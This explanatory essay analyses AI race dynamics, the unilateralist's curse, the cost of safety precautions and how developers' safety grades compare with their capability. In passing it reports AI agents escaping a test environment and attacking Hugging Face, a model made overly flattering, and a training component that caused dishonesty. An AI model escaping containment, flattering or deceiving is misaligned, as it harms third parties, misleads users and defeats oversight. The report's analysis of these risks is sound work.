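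Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but points out that institutions often deal with the problem already. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later stages of testing are meant to catch them. Markets similarly rely on entrepreneurs who pursue ideas most people consider worthless. He thinks the curse matters most for rare but extreme harms, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he names future AI as an example of all three.

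The curse also works in reverse when any one agent can block a project. If five agents each have a veto and the project is worth +1, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one of them wrongly blocks it. *ARCHES* suggests that each member of a committee might be able to order a shutdown, which has this drawback. It may be worth accepting if a wrong shutdown causes only delay and a wrong release causes a catastrophe. A joint pause in AI development that requires everyone to take part is vulnerable in the same way, because the developer that sees least value in it can end it.

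### How well does the model fit AI developers?

Developers use similar methods and read much of the same research, so their errors about danger are probably correlated, which weakens the curse. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one of five developers released a system with a V of −1 would fall from 58 to 41 per cent, and for ten developers from 82 to 54 per cent. But correlation also makes the remedies less effective, because a vote cannot correct a mistake that every developer has made.

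There is some sign that developers judge the danger similarly. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos Preview model because of its hacking abilities, and Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to give a similar model only to a small set of companies. This is weak evidence about how either company estimates danger, because selective access also suited them commercially by letting them keep control of the models and still sell them.

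Developers can also talk to one another, which the simple model rules out. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) describes the three companies sharing information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, though they did so to protect their own products. An example closer to the principle of conformity is the joint statement of 5 December 2026, in which OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Both had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

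That is how the first and third remedies are supposed to work, with shared evidence and some deference to an outside authority. This case was easier than most because neither company had to give up a product. The statement also notes that labs outside the United States do research too. Another lab that found the same weaknesses could publish them without consulting anybody, so communication reduces the curse only among those who take part.

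Releasing an AI system usually involves a series of decisions, which can lower or raise the risk. In June 2026, two months after holding back Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced a public model of the same class, Fable 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), Fable 5 blocks some risky requests about hacking and biology and passes them to an older model. A limited release gives the developer and its rivals a chance to correct their estimates before a wider one. But developers can also misjudge each new system. If five developers each made a new, independent error about each of three systems with a V of −1, the chance that somebody would release at least one of them would be 93 per cent. Releasing in stages helps only if the early stages reveal the danger, and it doesn't help after a developer has published a model's weights.

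Private gain makes a developer more likely to go ahead. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that developers will differ in their tolerance of risk and their concern for profit as well as in their beliefs. Suppose the profit from release is worth half a unit to each developer, so that it acts whenever its estimate is above −0.5. With a V of −1, one developer now goes ahead 31 per cent of the time, and at least one of five does so 84 per cent of the time. A shared optimistic bias of half a unit would have the same effect. Carlsmith adds that companies in other industries, such as pharmaceuticals, also compete to be first but don't abandon safety, possibly because regulation, legal liability and market forces stop them.

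These incentives may matter more than mistakes about the danger. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), rival labs develop AI faster than they would under a common rule, and competition for a commercial prize accounts for most of the difference.

When developers have different amounts to gain, the one that goes ahead may not be the one that most underestimates the danger. If the private gains of five developers varied as widely as their errors, the one most eager to proceed would overestimate the project's value by 0.82 on average, compared with 1.16 for the one with the largest overestimate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the curse as "the least cautious actor determining the outcome", which could refer to either developer. Better evidence might persuade a developer that underestimates the risk to hold back, but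 not one that understands the risk and accepts it for profit.

A developer might go ahead because it takes the danger seriously. The original model assumes that a project is worth the same whoever carries it out, but AI developers often believe that their own system would be safer than a rival's. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows that a developer with this belief is more willing to deploy first the worse it thinks a catastrophe would be. If several developers each believe they are the safest, most of them are wrong, and they all move faster because they fear one another.

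Something similar happened with the atomic bomb. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he concluded that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this started the British bomb project. Rotblat spoke up even though he had not underestimated the weapon, and he later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

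## Does the less cautious team tend to win a race?

A developer can judge the danger correctly and still lose to one that ignores it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that "those prepared to throw safety out the window" may be the first to build a superintelligence. How often the careless team wins depends on how much precautions slow development, compared with the effect of the teams' other differences.

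### Skill minus safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the race model in which only the first developer to arrive matters. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a ceiling m, and each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, defined as skill minus safety, builds its AI first. That AI causes a catastrophe with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety.

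The ceiling m determines how much skill matters. Going from no precautions to complete safety sets a team back by the whole gap between the most and least skilled teams possible if m is 1, but by only a quarter of that gap if m is 4.

Suppose a careful team with a safety of 0.9 races a careless one with a safety of 0.5. If they win, their chances of causing a catastrophe are 10 and 50 per cent. The careful team gives up 0.4 more of its score, so it wins only if its skill is more than 0.4 higher. Picture the two skills as a point in a square with sides of length m. The points where the careful team wins form a right-angled triangle whose two shorter sides have length m − 0.4, so its chance of winning is

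(m − 0.4)² / 2m²

When m is 1, the careful team wins 18 per cent of the time and the careless team wins 82 per cent. The total risk is therefore 0.82 × 50 + 0.18 × 10, or 42.8 per cent.

| Skill ceiling m | Careless team wins | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 82% | 42.8% |
| 2 | 68% | 37.2% |
| 4 | 59.5% | 33.8% |
| 10 | 53.9% | 31.6% |

If a coin toss decided the race, the risk would be 30 per cent. The tendency of less cautious teams to win therefore adds nearly 13 percentage points when m is 1 and less than 4 when m is 4. This tendency is strong where teams have similar skill and caution slows them a lot, and weak where skill, money or computing power decides the race.

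The careful team can also have those other advantages. If it has extra computing power worth 0.4 of skill, the race is even. If the extra is worth 0.8 and m is 1, the odds reverse, so the careful team wins 82 per cent of the time and the total risk falls to 17.2 per cent, well below the risk if a coin toss decided the winner.

### When teams choose how careful to be

The example fixes each team's safety level in advance, but in the original model the teams choose it. Each team wants its own AI to succeed, and a catastrophe is the worst outcome for everyone. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a catastrophe. Each team cuts safety until the added danger of cutting further would cancel out the better chance of winning. A team rarely benefits from cutting safety to nothing. *Superintelligence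 28*, an online guide to Bostrom's book on the subject, points out that such a team would be trying to take over a worthless world.

When teams choose in this way, the more cautious team tends to win. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a skill ceiling of 1, and each knows only its own skill. Each does best by choosing a safety equal to half its skill. A team with a skill of 0.8 chooses a safety of 0.4 and scores 0.4, while a team with a skill of 0.4 chooses 0.2 and scores 0.2. The more skilled team is also more careful, because its extra skill lets it choose more safety and still win. The average safety of all teams is 0.25, so a winner picked at random would carry a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. The actual winner has an average safety of 0.33, which lowers the risk to 66.7 per cent.

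The danger in this model comes from the pressure on both teams to cut corners, and the selection of the winner slightly reduces it. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) shows that when two competing teams know each other's skill, the leader still wins and is at least as careful as its rival.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find a similar pattern in a model of two states that can either race, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pause. In one of their four cases, "Subversion", the leading state pauses because it fears a catastrophe and is confident enough of winning, while the trailing state races because it sees a small chance to overtake. The less cautious state is then more likely to lose. If it overtook the leader one time in five, and only the winner's safety counted,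 the risk would be 3 per cent.

So careless teams win more often than careful ones only if their carelessness comes from something other than a lack of skill. It might come from underestimating the danger, as in the unilateralist's curse, or from caring less about a catastrophe. Two teams of similar skill that disagreed about the danger would behave much like the pair with fixed safety levels. Armstrong and colleagues leave out such disagreements, so their equilibrium probably makes selection look less harmful than it would be among real developers.

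### Knowing where the others stand

Armstrong and colleagues found that enmity raises the risk, and that teams can be more dangerous when they know more about one another. Their formulas give these risks for two teams:

| | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 1, enmity 1 | 50% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| m = 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
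| m = 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's skill, including its own. A team that learns it has little skill takes a risk by cutting its precautions. If everyone's skill is known, the danger comes from close races, where even a highly skilled leader cuts its precautions to stay ahead of a rival just behind it. Adding teams raises the risk in most cases, but it can lower the risk when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot.

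These results assume that the higher score always wins, however small the lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so that a higher score only improves a team's odds. They call a race "decisive" if a small lead improves the odds a great deal. Under their formula, luck weakens the careless team's advantage. If the careful and careless teams in the earlier example have equal skill, the careless one always wins the original race, and the total risk is 50 per cent. With luck added, it wins 92 per cent of the time at a decisiveness of 6 and 60 per cent at a decisiveness of 1, so the total risk falls to 47 and 34 per cent respectively.

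Luck also changes the finding about information. The risk is still lowest when teams know no one's skill, including their own. But if teams already know their own skill, telling them their rivals' skill can now reduce the risk. In the paper's main example (m = 1.44, enmity 0.9), this knowledge raises the risk only when decisiveness is above about 6, the level at which a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning. In less decisive races, it lowers the risk because teams that discover a wide gap compete less, and even close rivals gain little by cutting corners.

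The paper illustrates this with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal, and the United States believed it was far behind and rushed to build its own. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The other examples are the space race, South Africa's nuclear programme and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The paper has one case for each combination of a wide or narrow gap and public or private information, so the cases show how the mechanism might work but don't test it.

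Another reason to doubt that secrecy is safer is that it can make developers less willing to hold back. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its level of safety once, but real developers can watch their rivals and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time. A firm may hold back if it expects its rival to do the same. But the longer it can conceal a new capability, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival reacts, and the more tempting it is to speed up.

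### If caution does not slow a team

Subtracting safety from skill assumes that every precaution slows a team down. That is plausible for some precautions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. But how much a precaution slows a team matters as much as whether it does. If each unit of safety lowered a team's score by only a quarter as much, the careless team's advantage at m = 1 would shrink to what it was at m = 4.

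In comments that *Superintelligence 28* reproduces, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage doubted that the trade-off exists. He suggested that customers might reward ethical companies, and that safety and capability might support each other in systems that must work closely with people over long periods. If a precaution makes the product better, the careful team gains from taking it and selection favours caution. These models provide no evidence on whether safety work does slow AI developers.

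The length of the race also matters. In *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) gave teams that skip precautions a fixed advantage in speed and let strategies that earned more spread by imitation. When the goal was near, a team that always skipped precautions beat any rival that took them, unless a disaster stopped it. When teams moved 1.5 times as fast without precautions and skipping them had a 75 per cent chance of ending in disaster, careless teams made up 81 per cent of the population. When the chance was 90 per cent, they almost disappeared. When the goal was very distant, the final prize mattered little compared with the rewards and costs along the way, and the careful strategies did slightly better.

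Han and colleagues calculate that, for a near goal and the same speed advantage, everyone would be better off with precautions once the chance of disaster exceeded 33 per cent. But when teams copy more successful rivals, precautions spread only above 78 per cent. Between those figures, carelessness spreads even though it leaves everyone worse off.

In this model, a disaster harms only the team that skipped precautions. A careful team racing a careless one keeps what it earned along the way but doesn't get the final prize, so when the goal is near, careful teams do well mainly against each other. If a disaster destroyed both teams, the careful one could lose even those earnings.

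### If the runners-up deploy too

Whether the losing team also deploys its AI may matter more than which team wins. If both teams in the worked example deploy, and their risks are independent, the total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5, or 55 per cent, whichever finishes first. This holds even if the careful team has enough computing power to win nearly every time. If there is an even chance that the loser deploys too, the risk at m = 4 rises from 33.8 to 44.4 per cent. Which team finishes first still matters if the first AI can prevent later ones from doing harm, or if people learn enough from it to make the later ones safer.

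Deployment by the loser also changes how careful the teams choose to be. Emery-Xu and colleagues model this by making overall safety a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's safety. Suppose neither team knows its own or the other's skill, enmity and m are both 1, and the higher score always wins. If only the winner's safety counts, each team chooses a safety of 0.5 and the risk is 50 per cent. If both teams' safety counts equally, each chooses 0.25 and the risk is 75 per cent. Teams choose less safety in the second case because precautions still slow them down but, if they win, add only half as much to overall safety.

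An average probably understates the risk. For the careful and careless teams with fixed safety levels, weighting the teams equally gives a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe, while treating their risks as independent gives 55 per cent. In the average, the careful team's precautions offset some of the careless team's neglect, which could happen only if the careful team protected the world from its rival's AI.

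Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model deployment as a series of attempts instead. Each competitor can wait, use a version of the technology it understands fairly well, or use the most powerful version it can build, which is more likely both to win and to cause a disaster. The competitor using the more powerful version goes first. If its attempt fails harmlessly, the other competitor can try, and if neither wins or causes a disaster, the game continues. A careless competitor may therefore go first even against a more knowledgeable rival, if that rival waits or chooses a less powerful version.

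Weakening the reward for speed can reduce the risk of catastrophe even when every lab deploys. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three labs, where a catastrophe at any one ruins them all and a lab with a one-year head start has 2.5 times a rival's odds of winning the commercial prize. When the contest is made half as decisive, the labs take about 29 months instead of 18 to develop AI that surpasses human scientists, and the risk falls from 75 to 49 per cent. These figures describe an assumed scenario, not real labs. Because the modelled labs are identical, the whole reduction comes from all of them slowing down.

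## Does cutting safety corners make an AI developer faster in practice?

Selection favours careless developers only if caution carries a safety tax, which is the time, money, computing power or capability that a developer gives up to make its AI safer. For the leading developers, the parts of this tax that outsiders can measure were mostly small in 2025 and 2026, partly because these companies leave out some of the most demanding precautions.

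### What a delay costs in a close race

The same delay matters more when rivals are close. Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one capability score, and the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Between that month and June 2026, twelve models took and then lost the top place, each holding it for 53 days on average. A company's lead can last longer, because the next top model is often its own. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic's best model was 5.4 points ahead of Google's, which is 4.6 months of progress at 14 points a year. It was 10.5 points, or nine months, ahead of the best model from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

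These figures give a rough scale for the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. Suppose two teams' skills can differ by up to nine months, and a careful team loses d months to precautions its rival skips. The careful team then wins with probability (9 − d)² / (2 × 9²).

| Delay | Points lost | Share of a top model's 53 days | Share of the gap from Anthropic to Google | Careless team wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
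| One week | 0.3 | 13% | 5% | 53% |
| One month | 1.2 | 57% | 22% | 60% |
| Two months | 2.3 | 115% | 44% | 70% |
| Six months | 7.0 | 345% | 131% | 94% |

The last column is only an illustration. The scores are uncertain by about three points either way, and the nine-month spread already includes whatever time each company lost to its own precautions.

### Testing before release

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, but only days for newer models, sometimes less than a week. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* identifies the new model as o3 and adds that people involved found the testing less thorough. All of this comes from the one Financial Times story,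 which drew on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

The pressure to test less has grown. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's ranking for roughly a year, about twice as long as the six months spent testing it. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. A developer that tested for six months today could lose a lead that short before releasing anything.

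Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook OpenAI's o1 on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI regained the top place with o3 only 16 days later, on 16 April. Delaying o3 by a week for more testing would have extended Google's lead to 23 days. But Epoch AI dates the first publication of o3 to December 2024, nearly four months before its release. If testers had worked on early versions during those months, a longer test might have caused little or no delay, although they would still have had to check the final version.

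Testing before a public release also delays sales more than research, because the company can use the new model internally during the tests. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on their safety practices, notes that OpenAI completed external testing only after a period of broad internal use. Such use contributes a lot to research. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents now produce more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers work.

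A developer that skips a month of release tests reaches customers a month earlier, but it may not reach the next level of capability much sooner. Testing a model before employees use it widely, as the index recommends to OpenAI, would slow a developer down more, because it would delay research. Skipping that kind of precaution probably saves the most time, and outsiders are least likely to notice it.

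### Staff and computing power

The staff and computing power that developers give to safety are harder to quantify, and none of the index's 37 indicators measures either. The institute does say it found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, while its reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud some credit for having dedicated teams.

Suppose a developer's computing power triples every year and its progress depends only on the computing power it uses to improve its models. If it uses a tenth of its computing power for safety, the remainder equals the total it had 35 days earlier. It therefore stays 35 days behind where it would otherwise be, which is a quarter of the gap between Anthropic and Google. If its computing power only doubles every year, the delay is about eight weeks.

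In both cases the delay stays the same from year to year. It would grow if AI did so much of the research that a smaller research budget also slowed improvements to that AI. A careless developer could then pull further ahead every year.

Even the top-ranked companies in the index did not run some expensive tests. No company ran human uplift trials on the flagship models the institute assessed. These trials are controlled experiments that measure how much a model helps people cause serious harm. Almost no company had a truly independent body review its safety evaluations.

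OpenAI also told the institute that it had not trained GPT-5.5 to excel at dangerous tasks to see how harmful it could become. Instead, it tested a version without refusals, which it considered appropriate for a model whose weights it does not release. That may be reasonable, but it means that the current burden of safety work at these companies does not reflect everything reviewers ask for.

### Safeguards that users notice

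Safeguards continue to use computing power after release, and they cause some refused or weaker answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5's safeguards sent 2 per cent of the tasks in GDPval-AA, a benchmark of professional work, to an older model. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. Even if the older model had failed every task it was sent, Fable 5 would have lost at most 2 per cent of the benchmark's tasks.

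The effect is small on average, but some users are affected far more than others. Fable 5's safeguards cover questions about biology, chemistry and the life sciences, so a biologist could run into them all day. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes how Anthropic answered some of the complaints about Fable 5 with Claude Opus 5, which handles such questions itself because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in those areas. On the Artificial Analysis index at the time, Opus 5 scored 61, Fable 5 with its safeguards 60, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 59, so the safeguards had not put Anthropic behind. But Anthropic may not be able to relax its safeguards in the same way for a more dangerous model.

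Leaving out useful training can also make a model less capable. Anthropic dropped a business-skills training component from Claude Opus 4.8 after finding that it had contributed to dishonesty and other misbehaviour in the previous version. Opus 4.8 still scored 157.7 on Epoch AI's scale, up from 155.9 for its predecessor. It might have scored higher with the component, so this shows only that any loss was smaller than the gains from Anthropic's other changes.

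### Releases held back

The longest delay a leading developer has publicly accepted is probably the two months between Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview and its release of Fable 5. On the scale above, that is 44 per cent of Anthropic's lead over Google, and longer than a model usually stays at the top.

Yet Fable 5 immediately ranked first in Epoch AI's ranking, 0.8 points ahead of OpenAI's best model. Anthropic gave up sales and perhaps two months in first place, but its rivals did not pull ahead in that time. It was able to wait because it already had a very strong model in private. A company level with its rivals would have risked more by waiting. Anthropic might also have spent some of the two months on ordinary product work anyway.

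Governments can also impose delays. The Future of Life Institute reports that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security, and that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. If such restrictions depend on what a model can do, a developer cannot avoid the delay by skipping its own tests.

Caution can also lose a customer. Anthropic, concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, refused to let the Pentagon use its model without restrictions and lost the contract. xAI has committed to military AI "without ideological constraints". If a less cautious company wins such contracts, it can spend the money on its next model.

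### When caution pays for itself

Holden Karnofsky argued in July 2025 that a developer can gain a lot of safety for a small sacrifice (80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*). He worked at Anthropic, and his wife is its president and a co-founder, so he had a large financial stake in its success. He was defending his employer's strategy, but he also had inside knowledge of it.

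He compares safety techniques to solar power, which became competitive after heavy spending on research. A safety technique may likewise take a lot of work to invent and make practical, and then cost little to use. He gives the example of classifiers that block attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic had to work to make them function, and then work harder to make them cheap enough for other companies to adopt. He also cites reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. This safety technique also made the product easier to use.

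Karnofsky also thinks safety work partly offsets the tax by attracting staff. Many of Anthropic's best people work there because they want to do safety work, he says, and their talent gives the company some slack to do it. When the interviewer suggested that fiercer competition might eventually use up this slack, Karnofsky called that "a very strong possibility". He also said that high assurance of safety would require an end to the race and the same rules for everyone. His argument is therefore about the least burdensome precautions, which may remove a large share of the risk without making it low.

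Anthropic's later standing partly supports him. A year after the interview, it had both the highest safety grade and the highest capability score. But one company's success doesn't show how much faster it would have been without its safety work, or whether others could attract the same people. There may also be too few safety-minded researchers for every developer to gain an advantage by hiring them.

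Carelessness can also slow a developer down. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune reports that OpenAI paused some of its training in response. A week without training may slow a developer more than a week of release tests, since research can continue during the tests. The agents were already in a test when they escaped, so the incident is probably a reason to make tests more secure rather than to run more of them.

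Safety faults can also be product faults. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 after finding that it had made the model too flattering. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides, alleging that the companies' chatbots encouraged self-harm. Withdrawn updates and lawsuits give developers a reason to prevent frequent, visible harms, but a weaker reason to prevent a rare catastrophe, because a company can save money by skipping precautions for years without one happening.

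### Which companies are the most careful?

If carelessness made developers much faster, one might expect the least careful companies to have the strongest models. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes safety grades that allow a first comparison. Its Summer 2026 index covers nine companies. The institute chose them partly for their models' ranking on the website Arena and their continued investment in frontier systems, and partly to include at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia.

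The index uses 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai completed. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains that matched their expertise. They judged companies against absolute standards and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged the experts' grades within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

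The table compares the results with each company's best score on Epoch AI's scale at 1 September 2026.

| Company | Safety grade | Safety rank | Capability score | Capability rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1 | 162.48 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2 | 161.71 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 3 | 157.12 | 3 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 4 | 155.16 | 7 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 5 | 152.02 | 8 |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | 6 | 156.42 | 4 |
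| xAI | 0.65 | 7 | 156.15 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 8 | 155.18 | 6 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 9 | 142.51 | 9 |

Even Anthropic's score of 2.66 is only a C+. In existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities, no company scored above a D+. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, from −1 for exact opposites to 1 for a perfect match. Spearman's formula is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a company's two ranks and n is the number of companies. The squared differences add up to 30, so the correlation is 1 − 180/720, or 0.75. If the two orderings were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur between 2 and 5 per cent of the time.

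Another measure of capability gives a similar result. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic first, followed by OpenAI, Meta, xAI (now SpaceXAI), Moonshot, Z.ai and Google. Moonshot has no safety grade, so it is left out. With the other three graded companies placed below Google, the correlation between capability and safety grade is between 0.73 and 0.83, depending on how those three are ordered.

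On this evidence, carelessness is clearly not enough to put a developer in the lead. The correlation is much weaker evidence about whether carelessness makes a developer faster than it would otherwise have been.

### Why the correlation does not settle the matter

The result depends heavily on a few companies. On Epoch AI's scores, the top three and Mistral rank the same for carefulness as for capability. Among the five companies between them, the correlation is −0.5, so the more careful ones tend to be less capable. For the same five, the correlation is +0.7 using Artificial Analysis's ranking, which puts Alibaba above DeepSeek because their best open-weight models scored 40 and 36 points. Five companies are too few for either correlation to mean much.

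Adding one company could also weaken the overall correlation. Moonshot's best model scored 157.33 on Epoch AI's scale, slightly above Google's. If the institute had graded Moonshot and placed it last, the correlation for all ten companies would have fallen from 0.75 to 0.48.

Money and computing power may explain why the same companies do well on both lists. Suppose a rich company would otherwise finish six months before a poor one, but spends one month on precautions that the poor company skips. The rich company still finishes five months earlier, so it is both more careful and more capable, even though its precautions slowed it down. When teams choose their own level of safety, the race models also predict that more skilled teams will be more careful, because they can take more precautions and still stay ahead.

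Companies also get better grades for publishing what they do. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and the institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. A large company with lawyers and a policy department may therefore look better than a small one that takes the same precautions. Disclosure is probably not the whole explanation, though, because grades in the current harms domain, which relies more on safety benchmarks and documented incidents, have a correlation of 0.78 with Epoch AI's scores. But a more capable model may do better on safety benchmarks even if its developer took no more care.

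Following the same company over time avoids some of these problems. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the index, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. At the end of 2025, Meta's best model was 22 points behind the leader on Epoch AI's scale and xAI's was 8 points behind. By September 2026, the gaps were 7 and 6 points. Meta's gap therefore shrank by 15 points while its safety grade improved, and xAI's shrank by 2 points while its grade fell. But Meta started much further back and could spend heavily to catch up, so this is at best weak evidence that a company can improve its safety practices and still gain on its rivals.

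All of these comparisons concern the precautions companies take now, and the tax may rise as AI becomes more dangerous. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, was the first model the company rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk. A developer can limit a few risky uses of such a model without much delay. If it could not show that a later system was safe at all, it might have to stop. The four highest-graded companies have weakened or dropped their pledges to stop even if others continue. In the race model above, raising the tax from one week to six months increases the careless team's chance of winning from 53 to 94 per cent.

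## Does one reckless developer pull the others down to its level?

A careless developer adds risk through its own AI. It may also lead careful rivals to drop precautions to keep up. If so, it adds more to the total risk than its own AI does.

### Why every player ends up equally loose

Polborn's 2025 weakest-link model, in which looser restrictions make an AI both stronger and more dangerous, shows how this could happen. Each player chooses a level of looseness, x, and the probability of a catastrophe is F(m), where m is the highest x that anyone has chosen. If there is no catastrophe, player i wins a prize with probability

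xᵢᵃ / (x₁ᵃ + x₂ᵃ + … + xₙᵃ)

The formula can also describe how the players share a market. The exponent a measures how decisive a small advantage is. If one of two players is 10 per cent looser than the other, it wins 52 per cent of the time when a is 1 and 72 per cent when a is 10.

Every player loses 1 in a catastrophe, and winning is worth v, which differs between players. Someone with a v of 0.1 would accept at most a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe in return for a 10 per cent chance of winning. Polborn gives the example of Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, who learned in 1942 that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Compton first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to take any such chance, which amounts to a v of 0. He later settled on an upper limit of about three in a million for the chance of catastrophe.

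Only the riskiest player's x affects the chance of catastrophe. Any safer player can therefore loosen its restrictions almost to the riskiest player's level and improve its chance of winning without adding danger, so it always gains by loosening. An outcome is stable only if no player can gain by changing its x alone, so all the players have the same x in every stable outcome, however much their values differ.

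Whether a shared level of safety can hold depends on the player who values winning most, the one with the highest v. Nobody gains by tightening alone, because the rivals' AI would be as dangerous as before. Loosening beyond the shared level raises the risk but also improves the player's odds of winning. Both effects are the same size whichever player loosens, but better odds are worth most to the player with the highest v. The shared level can therefore hold exactly when that player has no reason to loosen further, however cautious the others are.

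Take two players, with a = 10 and F(x) = x − 0.1 for any x above 0.1. Below that level there is no risk. The keener player stops gaining from a small loosening when

a × v / (4 + 2v) = x / (1.1 − x)

where v is the keener player's value. The right-hand side is the percentage fall in the chance of avoiding catastrophe when x rises by 1 per cent. If both players have a v of 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.238, which gives an x of 0.212 and a risk of 11.2 per cent. If one player's v rises to 0.5 and the other's stays at 0.1, the left-hand side is 1, x is 0.55 and the risk is 45 per cent. The cautious player's values are the same in both cases, but it faces four times the risk in the second.

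Those are the safest stable levels. Maximal recklessness is also always stable, because a player that became more careful alone would lose the prize without making anyone safer. Both players would prefer to stay at the completely safe level of 0.1, where each would win half the time with no risk of catastrophe, but neither can rely on the other to stay there.

Reducing a, the advantage of being looser, makes restraint easier. In the 45 per cent case, halving a from 10 to 5 lowers the risk to 27 per cent, and if a is 1, complete safety can be stable. If a is high enough, maximal recklessness is the only stable outcome, even when winning is worth very little compared with avoiding a catastrophe. Two rivals are the worst case as long as no player's v is above 1, because with more rivals, being slightly looser is less likely to decide who wins.

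### If the careful player refuses to follow

In this model, matching a reckless rival is harmful even though the follower adds no risk of its own. The reckless player goes as far as 0.55 only because the cautious one keeps up.

If the cautious player could commit to the completely safe level, the keen player's best response would be an x of about 0.136. It would then win the prize 96 per cent of the time, so going further would add danger for very little gain. The risk would fall from 45 per cent to 3.6 per cent. The cautious player would almost always lose the contest, but its expected loss would fall from 0.42 to 0.03.

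The promise is hard to keep. Once the keen player had settled at 0.136, the cautious player could loosen to the same level without adding risk and win half the time. The keen player would then loosen again, and the two would climb back towards 0.55. A pledge to hold back therefore lowers the risk only if rivals believe the developer won't revise it.

It also has to affect what the rival does. A developer that would choose 0.55 whatever anyone else did, perhaps because it doesn't believe in the danger, would keep the risk at 45 per cent even if every other developer were perfectly careful.

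Real developers may not all end up equally safe. Polborn assumes that loosening requires no investment, and notes that if it did, players who cared much less about winning might stay safer than the rest. The model also treats developers' risks as overlapping completely. If they are at least partly independent, a careful developer that loosens adds risk of its own, which gives it a reason to stop earlier.

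### What Anthropic will do alone

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out dangerous abilities a model might acquire and the safeguards each would require. If Anthropic could not put those safeguards in place in time, it was supposed to pause.

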